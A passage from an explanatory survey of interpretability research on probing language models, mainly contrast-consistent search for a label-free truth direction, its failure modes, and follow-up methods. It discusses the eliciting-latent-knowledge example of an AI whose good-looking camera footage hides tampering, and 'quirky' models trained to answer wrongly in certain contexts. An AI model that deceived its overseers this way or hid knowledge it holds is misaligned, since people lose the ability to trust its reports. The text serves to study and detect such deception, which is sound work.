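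In Llama 3.1 8B, these vectors identified the right parent 52% of the time for research topics, 68% for locations and 93% for organizations. A standard linear classifier did worse in every domain, even though it was trained on some of the test data. Sakata and colleagues then subtracted one parent's vector from a child's activation and added another's. This made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35–67% of cases, depending on the domain. For example, they could change the model's prediction for the Indian city of Silvassa to Japan, but could not change its prediction for LeBron James to tennis player. Random vectors would not pass these tests, so the objection about free geometry is much weaker here.

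The maps needed only about 150–250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,000–5,000. Each domain tended to have its own subspace, but the hierarchies had a similar form in each one. A model could therefore represent places and organisms in similar ways without a single direction for "is a kind of" or "is part of". The researchers kept only facts already stored in the model, so the scores measure how it represents those hierarchies, not how many it has stored.

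A simplex takes up several dimensions, but it isn't irreducible under the definition of Engels and colleagues. Because its corners are alternatives, each can have its own direction, so the simplex reduces to a collection of one-dimensional features.

### When no linear readout exists

Circles and helices contradict the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis if it allows each feature only one dimension. They are still linear in a broader sense. Engels and colleagues describe an activation as a sum of features, each in a small linear subspace that may have two or more dimensions. Linear probes also work on a circle. For example, the dot product with Friday's point is 1 for Friday, 0.62 for Thursday and Saturday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Friday.

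In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to memorize and repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, marked each token's position by the magnitude of its contribution rather than by its direction. The researchers compare this representation to an onion because any direction cuts across several layers.

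Decimal digits illustrate the problem in simplified form. Suppose a network stores the sequence 1, 2 as 0.12, the sequence 1, 3 as 0.13 and the sequence 2, 2 as 0.22. In increasing order of the stored number, the second digits are 2, 3 and 2, so a linear probe with one threshold cannot separate the 2s from the 3, however much data it has. The stored number contains both digits, but a decoder has to identify and remove the first before it can read the second.

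The structures therefore put pressure on different claims:

| Structure | Can separate one-dimensional features describe it? | Can linear probes read its values? |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | Yes | Yes |
| Categories as a simplex | Yes | Yes |
| Days on a circle | No | Yes |
| Means on a curve | No | Yes, with a different direction for each part of the curve |
| Onion code | No | No |

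The onion code shows that a neural network can learn a representation that linear probes would miss. But it comes from tiny networks trained on one artificial task, and networks with 128 or more units learned to store each position in its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues found that those larger networks' representations were also compatible with onion-based mechanisms, so finding a linear code doesn't rule out a nonlinear one alongside it. Large language models have far more dimensions and less need to pack tokens this tightly, but researchers who test only linear interventions would be unlikely to notice an onion code if a model used one.

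## Contrast-consistent search: finding a truth direction without labels

The probes for places, dates and game boards all needed examples with known answers, which nobody can supply for facts that people can't check.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. In some of these videos, the diamond appears safe only because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it.

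One could train an extra part of the network, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" based on the AI's internal computation. People would supply the right answers for situations they fully understand and hope the reporter also answers honestly in harder ones.

At least two reporters would fit those answers. A direct translator reports what the AI represents about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. As long as people judge every training example correctly, the two give identical answers and so have the same loss. They differ only when the tampering is too sophisticated for a person to notice, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

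Christiano and colleagues look for a training strategy that would work even in the worst case. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) study a similar problem through experiments on existing models. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings may make errors that the raters miss. Burns and colleagues therefore developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses neither human labels nor the model's own answers.

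### From a question to a contrast pair

CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The input is a set of yes-no questions without the correct answers. The researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For "Are cats mammals?", the "Yes" version is true and the "No" version is false, but CCS doesn't use this information. Any two answers that exclude each other will work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a movie review.

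Contrast-consistent search runs the model on both versions and saves the activation for the last token of each, normally from the last layer. The two activations, h⁺ and h⁻, differ in two ways, because h⁺ follows "Yes" while h⁻ follows "No", and because one belongs to a true statement and the other to a false one.

A small example shows why the first difference is a problem. Suppose activations had two numbers. The first is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one:

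| Correct answer | h⁺ (ends in "Yes") | h⁻ (ends in "No") |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (5, 1) | (−5, −1) |
| No | (5, −1) | (−5, 1) |

A probe that reads the first number would classify every "Yes" version as true and every "No" version as false. Its answers would never contradict each other, but they would be useless.

Burns and colleagues remove this difference by subtracting the average h⁺ from every h⁺ and the average h⁻ from every h⁻. If both correct answers are equally common, the averages in the example are (5, 0) and (−5, 0). Subtracting them makes the first number 0 everywhere, so only the second still distinguishes the two versions. Subtracting a single average of all the activations would change nothing, because that average is (0, 0). Centering the two groups separately removes only differences that are the same for every question.

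### The consistency and confidence losses

The probe has the same form as in logistic regression, with a direction θ and a constant b, and turns each centered activation into a number between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be the result for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the result for the "No" version. If p is the probability that a statement is true, p⁺ and p⁻ should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalizes any departure from this:

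(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))².

The confidence loss penalizes a pair in which neither version gets a low probability:

min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Training chooses θ and b to minimize the sum of the two losses, averaged over all the pairs. For a new question, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are both estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, so the prediction is their average,

½(p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)).

Suppose p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3. The consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, and the prediction is ½(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75. The table compares this pair with some extreme cases:

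| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could get a perfect score on the consistency loss alone by outputting 0.5 for everything, or on the confidence loss alone by outputting 0 for everything. Only a probe that gives one version a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0 does well on both.

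Training starts from random weights, so different runs can produce different probes. For each probe, Burns and colleagues therefore ran the training ten times and kept the result with the lowest loss. This selection doesn't require labels either.

### What the confidence loss contributes

Burns and colleagues introduced the confidence loss to stop the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the loss does more than prevent this solution. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one loss removed at a time. On a dataset of statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with both losses, 98% with only the confidence loss and 70% with only the consistency loss. Four other datasets showed a similar pattern. Blocking the all-0.5 solution by other means, such as fixing the length of θ, didn't make up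 for the missing confidence loss.

Their explanation is that a probe can look consistent just because the activations barely vary along its direction. Suppose the two versions of a question have projections of 0.02 and 0.01 along one direction. They lie on the same side of zero, so the direction doesn't separate them. But the probabilities are 0.505 and 0.5025, so the consistency loss is only about 0.00006. Another direction, with projections of 3 and −2, separates the two versions clearly, yet its consistency loss is about 0.005, some 90 times as large.

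Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be relative to how much the activations vary. For one pair, this means dividing the square of the summed projections by the sum of their squares. The first direction gets 0.03² / (0.02² + 0.01²) = 1.8, and the second gets 1² / (3² + 2²), or about 0.08, so the second is far more consistent by this measure. The confidence loss approximates this correction by pushing θ toward high-variance directions, even when truth is not among them.

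The relative version has an exact solution, which needs no random starts. Where CCS gave reliable results, the exact solution had nearly the same accuracy.

### Which end of the direction is "true"?

The last two rows in the loss table have the same total loss but opposite predictions. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p, so a probe that gave true statements high probabilities now gives them low ones. The loss for a perfectly consistent pair doesn't change. CCS therefore finds a direction that separates the two versions of each question but doesn't determine which end corresponds to "true".

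Reversing the probe can slightly change the loss for an inconsistent pair. In the worked example, it changes 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.7, which leaves the consistency loss at 0.01 but lowers the confidence loss from 0.09 to 0.04. This change doesn't help identify the true end, because it depends only on whether the two probabilities add up to more or less than 1. Schouten and Bloem use a symmetric confidence loss from earlier work, which squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This loss is 0.04 both before and after the reversal.

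In an appendix, Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell, without labels, which end of the probe's scale means true. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" at one end and "Spiders are insects" at the other. If exactly one of these is true, then "Cats are mammals and spiders are insects" is false, so the end where the probe puts this combined statement is the false end. The approach assumes that the model also represents the truth of combined statements and that the probe works on them.

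Burns and colleagues instead computed the accuracy under both labelings of each test set and published the higher one. This method uses the correct answers, but only to choose between the two labelings. Taking the higher accuracy also prevents any probe from scoring below 50%. On 400 test questions, a probe that guessed at random would score about 52% on average.

When some correct answers are known, a few are enough to make this choice. If a probe is right 71% of the time under the better labeling, checking it against 25 questions with known answers would pick that labeling about 99% of the time. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false or unsupported model outputs, trains CCS without labels and then uses them only to orient the score. For questions that people can't answer, a researcher would have to orient the probe on easier questions and hope that the same end still meant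 "true".

### Accuracy on six models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense, and whether one text implies another. They took 1,000 questions from each (500 from the smallest), trained on 60%, and tested on the rest. They balanced the data so that each of the two possible answers was correct equally often, and averaged the results over about nine wordings of each task.

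The researchers mainly compared CCS with the model's own zero-shot answers, given without worked examples in the prompt. Models often favor one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers calibrated these answers by shifting the threshold until the model chose each option half the time. They also trained a logistic regression probe with labels as a ceiling for CCS's performance.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labeled probe |
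|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The mean excludes the sixth model, T0, because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. T0's own answers were 90.5% accurate, compared with 77.6% for CCS.

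Most of the four-point gain comes from T5, and without T5 the average gain is just under two points. CCS closes about a quarter of the accuracy gap between the models' answers and the probe trained on labels. Some of the remaining gap may reflect dataset conventions that the probe learned from the labels, such as what counts as one text implying another, rather than knowledge that CCS missed. CCS's accuracy also varied less across prompt wordings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot answers.

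Many readers were impressed that the method worked without labels, and the results support that claim. They are weaker evidence about what the models know, because Burns and colleagues scored CCS against the datasets' correct answers. A probe that perfectly read a model's mistaken view would be marked wrong.

Some of the models had also learned from labels. RoBERTa and DeBERTa don't generate text, so to get answers from them, the researchers first trained both on labeled pairs of sentences. UnifiedQA's training had included one of the ten datasets. CCS was right 61.7% of the time on GPT-J, the only one of the six models that, like most current chat models, reads text strictly left to right and predicts the next token.

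### Misleading prompts

CCS is most useful if it still works when a model's answers are wrong. To test this, Burns and colleagues put a series of questions with absurd answers before each prompt, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the bad answers while still representing the right ones.

The prefix affected UnifiedQA roughly as hoped. The accuracy of its calibrated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models, whose answers lost no more than about three points, so their results don't really test whether CCS is robust. In DeBERTa, CCS accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.4%, a larger drop than that of the answers, which went from 76.3% to 75.5%.

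It isn't clear why UnifiedQA's answers got worse. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have disrupted the model more than the falsehoods did. On movie reviews, the prefix with absurd answers made "positive" and "negative" less likely and irrelevant tokens, many of them numbers, more likely. Several of the absurd answers were also numbers, which the researchers see as some evidence that the model was imitating the prefix. The same shift could also occur if the prefix had disrupted the model's ability to do the task. In either case the model was not concealing an answer, and Burns and colleagues say they did not test CCS on active lying or deception.

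A later paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), comes closer to such a test by examining models trained to give untrue outputs in certain contexts. In the middle layers, probes fitted to truthful examples also worked well on untruthful ones, whether or not the probes were trained with labels. This is better evidence that a model can represent an answer it doesn't give, though the researchers had trained these models to behave that way.

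### Transfer, middle layers and uninformative outputs

A probe that worked on only one dataset might have picked up a quirk of that dataset. Burns and colleagues therefore trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. On most datasets, the transferred probe did about as well as one trained on the same data. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly above the 71.2% for CCS without transfer. The researchers suggest that correct and incorrect answers may be especially easy to tell apart on simple tasks like this one.

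They conclude that models may have a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the task. Two details of the method weaken the evidence. They centered the activations separately for each dataset, so a probe needs a batch of unlabeled questions from a new task before it can answer any of them. They also used the better of the two labelings for each test set, so a direction that meant "true" for reviews and "false" for news topics would get full credit. The transfer scores therefore show that one direction separates the answers in many tasks, but not that the same end of that direction always means "true".

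In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better in the middle layers than in the last layer, which suggests that it does more than recover the answer the model is about to give. The UnifiedQA result with the misleading prefix came from the encoder, the part that reads the input. In the decoder, which produces the output, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as it lowered the accuracy of the model's answers.

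The clearest evidence comes from a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words. The researchers gave it Amazon reviews with no words hidden and put the answer in the middle of the prompt, so its output at the last token was unlikely to reveal the sentiment. A classifier based on that output was 71.6% accurate, while CCS reached 93.7% using the activation at the same token. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites Burns and colleagues to support the view that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. The DeBERTa result supports this view for the sentiment of product reviews, one of the easiest properties to find in a language model.

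### How reliable CCS is on later models

Burns and colleagues say CCS works only if the model can judge whether an input is true and does so while processing the input, in a way that a direction can capture. They say it isn't clear when these conditions hold.

Schouten and Bloem's results for Llama-2-7b show how much this varies by dataset. They trained each probe from 30 random starting points on activations from layer 16:

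| Dataset | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 100% | 0 |
| Cities and their countries | 99% | 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 0 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 71% | 14 |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 59% | 6 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 54% | 6 |

On SNLI, the random starting point alone could make the difference between a good probe and a poor one.

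*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared CCS with ICM, a newer label-free method. On GSM8K math problems, CCS scored 67% and ICM scored 77%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, CCS scored 63% and ICM scored 90.9%. CCS scored lower even though its results came from the best layer and the better of the two labelings.

CCS can score poorly even when the model has a truth direction, because it rewards any feature that takes opposite values in the two versions of a question, not only truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that people can't detect and that are more prominent to the model than truth. Schouten and Bloem found that CCS was least reliable on datasets whose contrast pairs did not isolate a single feature.

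## Whether unlabeled search finds knowledge or the most prominent feature

Burns and colleagues designed CCS on the assumption that few features of a model behave like truth, which takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. If many features behave this way, a low CCS loss is little evidence that a probe has found truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest CCS loss. In the paper's experiments, CCS often found a random word or a character's opinion instead of the right answer.

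### Any yes-or-no property reaches the lowest loss

Take any property of the questions, such as whether a question has more than ten words. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the others, and consider a probe that outputs p⁺ = h for the "Yes" version of each question and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" version. Its consistency loss is

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0,

and its confidence loss is

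min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is always 0. Its prediction is ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h. The probe has the lowest possible loss, yet it reports only the length of the question.

A second theorem starts from a trained probe. Reversing the probe's answers, whether to every question or to just one, leaves the symmetric version of the loss unchanged. Reversing its answers to a chosen set of questions can therefore produce any pattern of answers with the same loss.

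Both proofs treat a probe as a rule that can output anything for any question, whereas CCS fits a weighted sum of activations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express a given property, and that training may not find it. But the restriction to linear probes rules out little when there are only a few hundred training questions, because some direction will normally fit almost any pattern of answers to them, just as a labeled probe can fit random labels when it has few examples. Such a direction would fail on new questions unless the model represented the property that determines those answers. The theorems therefore undermine the inference that a probe with low loss has found truth, but only experiments can determine which probe CCS learns in practice.

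### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues inserted distractions into prompts for Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 model. The main task was to classify IMDb movie reviews as positive or negative. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points and reported every result, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten. They also tested two methods that use the same contrast pairs without the CCS losses. One classifies by the first principal component of the differences h⁺ − h⁻, and the other, k-means, sorts the differences into two clusters.

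In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. All the methods had classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to about 50%. The principal component and k-means separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead. The CCS results depended on the starting point, but a substantial number of runs distinguished the two words with 100% accuracy.

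This is puzzling at first, because both versions of a question end in the same word. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would output 1 for both versions, which gives a consistency loss of 1. To get a low loss, CCS needs a feature that combines the random word with the answer:

| End of the prompt | Value of the combined feature |
|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 |
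| "positive. Shed" | −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | 1 |

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) attributes the effect of distractions to a feature that combines two others, on the assumption that models give some such combinations a direction of their own. The combined feature has opposite values on the two versions of each question, as CCS requires. It averages 0 over the "positive" versions and 0 over the "negative" ones, so centering the two groups doesn't remove it.

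On DBpedia, a set of texts to classify by topic, the principal component and k-means still found the right answer, because it was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the random word. The random words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, although some CCS runs on it found the random word.

A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated her opinion of the review's sentiment. The researchers chose that opinion at random. All three unlabeled methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the actual sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a similarly clear effect appeared only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

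However, these probes may have detected whether two words in the prompt match, rather than anyone's beliefs. Alice's opinion contains "positive" or "negative", and so does the answer at the end of the prompt. A feature for whether these words match would take opposite values in the two versions of the prompt and predict Alice's opinion perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit this explanation equally well.

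The third experiment avoided the problem by leaving Alice's opinion of the final text unstated. The prompt showed her classifying a few texts by topic, correctly except when the text was about a company, and explained that she disliked capitalism and avoided saying "company". For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, although they performed well on other topics. The principal component and k-means still classified the texts about companies correctly.

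Later tests make this result look less general. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the company experiment on three other models, where CCS remained accurate. Random words and Alice's stated opinion still misled CCS in their tests, but her opinion usually had a weaker effect than in the original experiments.

Even an ordinary change in a prompt's wording can affect what unlabeled search finds. Laurito and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, on a set of claims that includes common misconceptions. The first principal component was 66% accurate with the original prompt and 79% accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret each claim literally and watch out for myths. A labeled probe scored 81% with either prompt, which suggests that the instruction made the right answer more prominent but not much easier to detect with labels.

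### How much the contrast pairs contribute

Emmons (2023) noticed that the first principal component was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments, averaging 69.2% accuracy compared with 71.2% for CCS. This suggests that most of CCS's success comes from the contrast pairs, and little from its new loss. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal component agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

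The similarity is less surprising once we write out the variance. For a given direction, let x and y be the projections of a pair's two centered activations. Both average zero over the dataset, so the variance of their difference is

E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy],

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the projections are far from zero, which resembles the confidence loss. The last term adds to the variance when x and y have opposite signs, which resembles the consistency loss. The first principal component maximizes the total, so it favors both properties without a special loss function.

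It also favors whichever feature is strongest. Suppose that truth gives projections of 1 and −1, in either order, and that the combined "Banana" feature gives 2 and −2. The differences are ±2 for truth and ±4 for the "Banana" feature, so their variances are 4 and 16, and the first principal component would align with the "Banana" feature.

The CCS loss does help in some cases. Schouten and Bloem also trained probes on the activation at a period placed after the answer in Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model:

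| Dataset | CCS, median of 30 runs | First principal component | Best of the next four components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 92% | 56% | 94% |
| Cities and their countries | 98% | 51% | 97% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 92% |

The period's activation probably varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the answer. If x and y were uncorrelated and each had a variance of 3 along some direction, their difference would have a variance of 6. This is larger than the variance of 4 for truth in the example, even though the direction doesn't separate the two versions. Emmons's finding therefore holds for the original experiments but not for every choice of token.

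The confidence loss itself biases CCS toward prominent directions. On IMDb, probes that Schouten and Bloem trained with only this loss had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the activations' first principal component.

The researcher's choice of questions partly determines how prominent truth is. The original experiments used equal numbers of questions with each answer, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that CCS can fail when the numbers are unequal. Suppose the "Yes" version has a truth value of 1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no. If 90% of the answers are yes, the average is 0.8, and centering changes the values to 0.2 and −1.8. Their variance falls from 1 to 0.36, so the search could now select a distracting feature with half the variance it would have needed before. Balancing the dataset requires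 some knowledge of the answers, which weakens the claim that the method needs no labels.

### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before training the probe. They average the two activations of each pair, which cancels features with opposite values in the two versions, such as truth, but keeps features the versions share, such as the word "Banana". They then cluster these averages and center the "positive" and "negative" versions separately within each cluster.

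Within a "Banana" cluster, the combined feature is 1 for every "positive" version and −1 for every "negative" version, so centering removes it. Centering preserves truth if each answer is correct about equally often within the cluster, but would remove it too if every question had the same correct answer.

The method, called cluster normalization, often helped in Mistral-7B:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centering | Cluster normalization | Labeled probe |
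|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | First principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The clustering method barely changed how accuracy varied with the wording of the instructions. Laurito and colleagues say it doesn't distinguish knowledge from simulated knowledge. Clustering can isolate a distraction that is the same in both versions of a question, but a model's representation of what a character believes about each answer would differ between the versions, just as truth does.

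According to Schouten and Bloem, the VINC method (Belrose et al., 2024) extends the principal-component approach with a term for paraphrase invariance, which favors directions that give similar readings when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. This could rule out a direction that tracks a random word, if the paraphrases don't preserve the word, but not one that tracks Alice's opinion, which stays the same however one phrases it. VINC can also use labels, which could help identify truth, but the search would then no longer be unlabeled.

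### Checking a probe with reversed statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check whether an ordinary CCS probe treats opposed statements consistently. They pair a harmful statement about a social group with a safe one, and follow each with "Yes" or "No". From the four resulting probabilities, they calculate a contradiction index,

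p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No),

which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

In larger models such as Llama 3 8B, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the average index by 0.32. The average index differed by only 0.07 between pairs built by negation and pairs that also included freer rewordings. This is some evidence that the probes respond to the meaning of "not".

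The index doesn't test whether the probe has found truth, though. In an illustration by Sadiekh and colleagues, a probe that favors the safe statement scores 0.17 and one that favors the harmful statement scores 0.20, so both look consistent. A probe that tracks how kind a statement sounds could also score low. Sadiekh and colleagues say they aim to evaluate the probe's consistency rather than improve its performance, so the method is better described as a diagnostic than a repair.

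### Listing every direction that separates the pairs

In the tests by Schouten and Bloem, the accuracy of CCS on SNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence implies another, ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 runs. One version of their exact solution replaces the random search with a matrix,

M = Σ (h⁺h⁻ᵀ + h⁻h⁺ᵀ),

where the sum covers all the centered pairs. For a direction θ of length 1, θᵀMθ is twice the sum of (θ · h⁺)(θ · h⁻), which is very negative when the two versions lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M stretches or reverses without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which M does so. The eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue is the direction that best separates the pairs by this measure.

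On SNLI, this direction was 82% accurate. A second version, which divides by how much the activations vary along each direction, was 73% accurate. Neither version specifically selects for truth. In the earlier example, the products are −1 for truth and −4 for the "Banana" feature, so the first version would select "Banana". Dividing by the variance would produce a tie, because both features are perfectly consistent.

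The eigenvalues are more useful for diagnosis. On Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was clearly larger in magnitude than the rest, so the pairs differed mainly along a single direction. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on SNLI and, in general, on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

On COPA, the dataset about causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The leading direction was useless for predicting the right answer, so Schouten and Bloem examined the examples with the most extreme projections. It appeared to track whether the answer described something good or bad, as in "His guests were gracious" against "His guests went hungry". The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of the 30 CCS runs.

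The researchers needed the examples to interpret the first direction and the labels to recognize the second. When several eigenvalues stand out, a researcher knows to look for more than one feature but can't tell from the eigenvalues which one represents truth. A single large eigenvalue doesn't prove that the feature represents truth either, since a sufficiently strong distracting feature could also produce one.

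### Models trained to make errors

Testing these methods properly requires a model that represents an answer it doesn't give, on questions where the researcher knows the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 96 such models by training eight language models separately on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". For addition, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

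The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered,

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained to predict Bob's answers in his contexts set the floor, with an average AUROC of 0.53. A probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts set the ceiling, with an average of 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

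| Probe | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 72% |
| Difference of means | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 68% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 60% |
| CCS | 54% |
| First principal component of pair differences | 54% |

All seven methods recovered at least half of the gap, so the correct answers remained readable in contexts where the models had learned to give wrong ones. The best method recovered 89% of the gap when tested on all of Bob's questions, not just the hard ones. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead of the truth, so Mallen and colleagues picked the earliest layer where a probe achieved nearly its best performance on Alice's questions.

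CCS and the principal component rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers. If they worked in Alice's contexts, they usually worked in Bob's too, which is useful for detecting untruthful outputs. But they were sensitive to wording. With a mixture of prompt formats in Mistral 7B, the share CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, while logistic regression on the same kind of pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

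Because CCS doesn't need labels, a researcher can also train it on the hard questions and on Bob's contexts. With this extra data, the share recovered fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and from 54% to 36% for the principal component, even though the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true". One possible reason is that the extra data made other features, such as Bob's answers, more prominent. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.

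They also tried to flag Bob's contexts without trying to recover the right answers. They recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the responses to a new question were by comparison. The best versions of this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a warning could help when nobody can check the answer.

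### The model's knowledge and a character's beliefs

Alice is always right in the quirky models' training data, so a probe that recovers the correct answer in Bob's contexts could be detecting either what the model represents as true or what it represents as Alice's answer. The experiment can't distinguish the two, and a similar problem arises for models not trained to play two characters.

A model that predicts text from the internet has to continue the writing of people who disagree. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. For example, an astrologer's beliefs help predict the astrologer's next sentence. Those beliefs can also be consistent, since an astrologer who thinks that Mars affects people's moods will reject the statement that it doesn't. A direction for the astrologer's beliefs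 could therefore get a low CCS loss, and requiring consistency across paraphrases or combined statements wouldn't exclude it.

There is still reason to think a model can represent a situation separately from a character's beliefs about it. Suppose a story says that Tom put his keys in a drawer and that his sister moved them while he was out. To predict the rest, the model should expect Tom to look in the drawer and find it empty, which requires tracking both where the keys are and where he thinks they are. But the keys' location is a fact only within the story, so this ability doesn't guarantee that the model separately represents what is true in the real world.

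According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns responds that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, in which case researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many. Even with a short list, researchers would need a test to choose among the features. Questions with known answers could rule out a feature that tracks the astrologer's beliefs, but not one that tracks the beliefs of a well-informed person who is right about everything the researchers can check. A probe that reads that person's beliefs would be the human simulator from the diamond problem.

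## Representation engineering: reading concepts from contrasting prompts

CCS uses the logic of negation to look for truth without naming it, but many other features satisfy the same logic. In representation engineering, researchers name the concept in the prompt. For example, they might ask a model how truthful an answer is and record its activations just before it replies. Zou and colleagues used one such method to look for truthfulness, happiness, risk, power and many other concepts.

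### Patterns instead of circuits

Much research on the inside of neural networks traces circuits, groups of connected neurons or attention heads that carry out a particular computation. This work tries to build an explanation up from small parts. Zou and colleagues instead start with a high-level concept and look for a pattern of activity across an entire layer. They compare this choice to a divide in neuroscience, where some explain thought through connections among particular neurons and others through the activity of whole populations of neurons.

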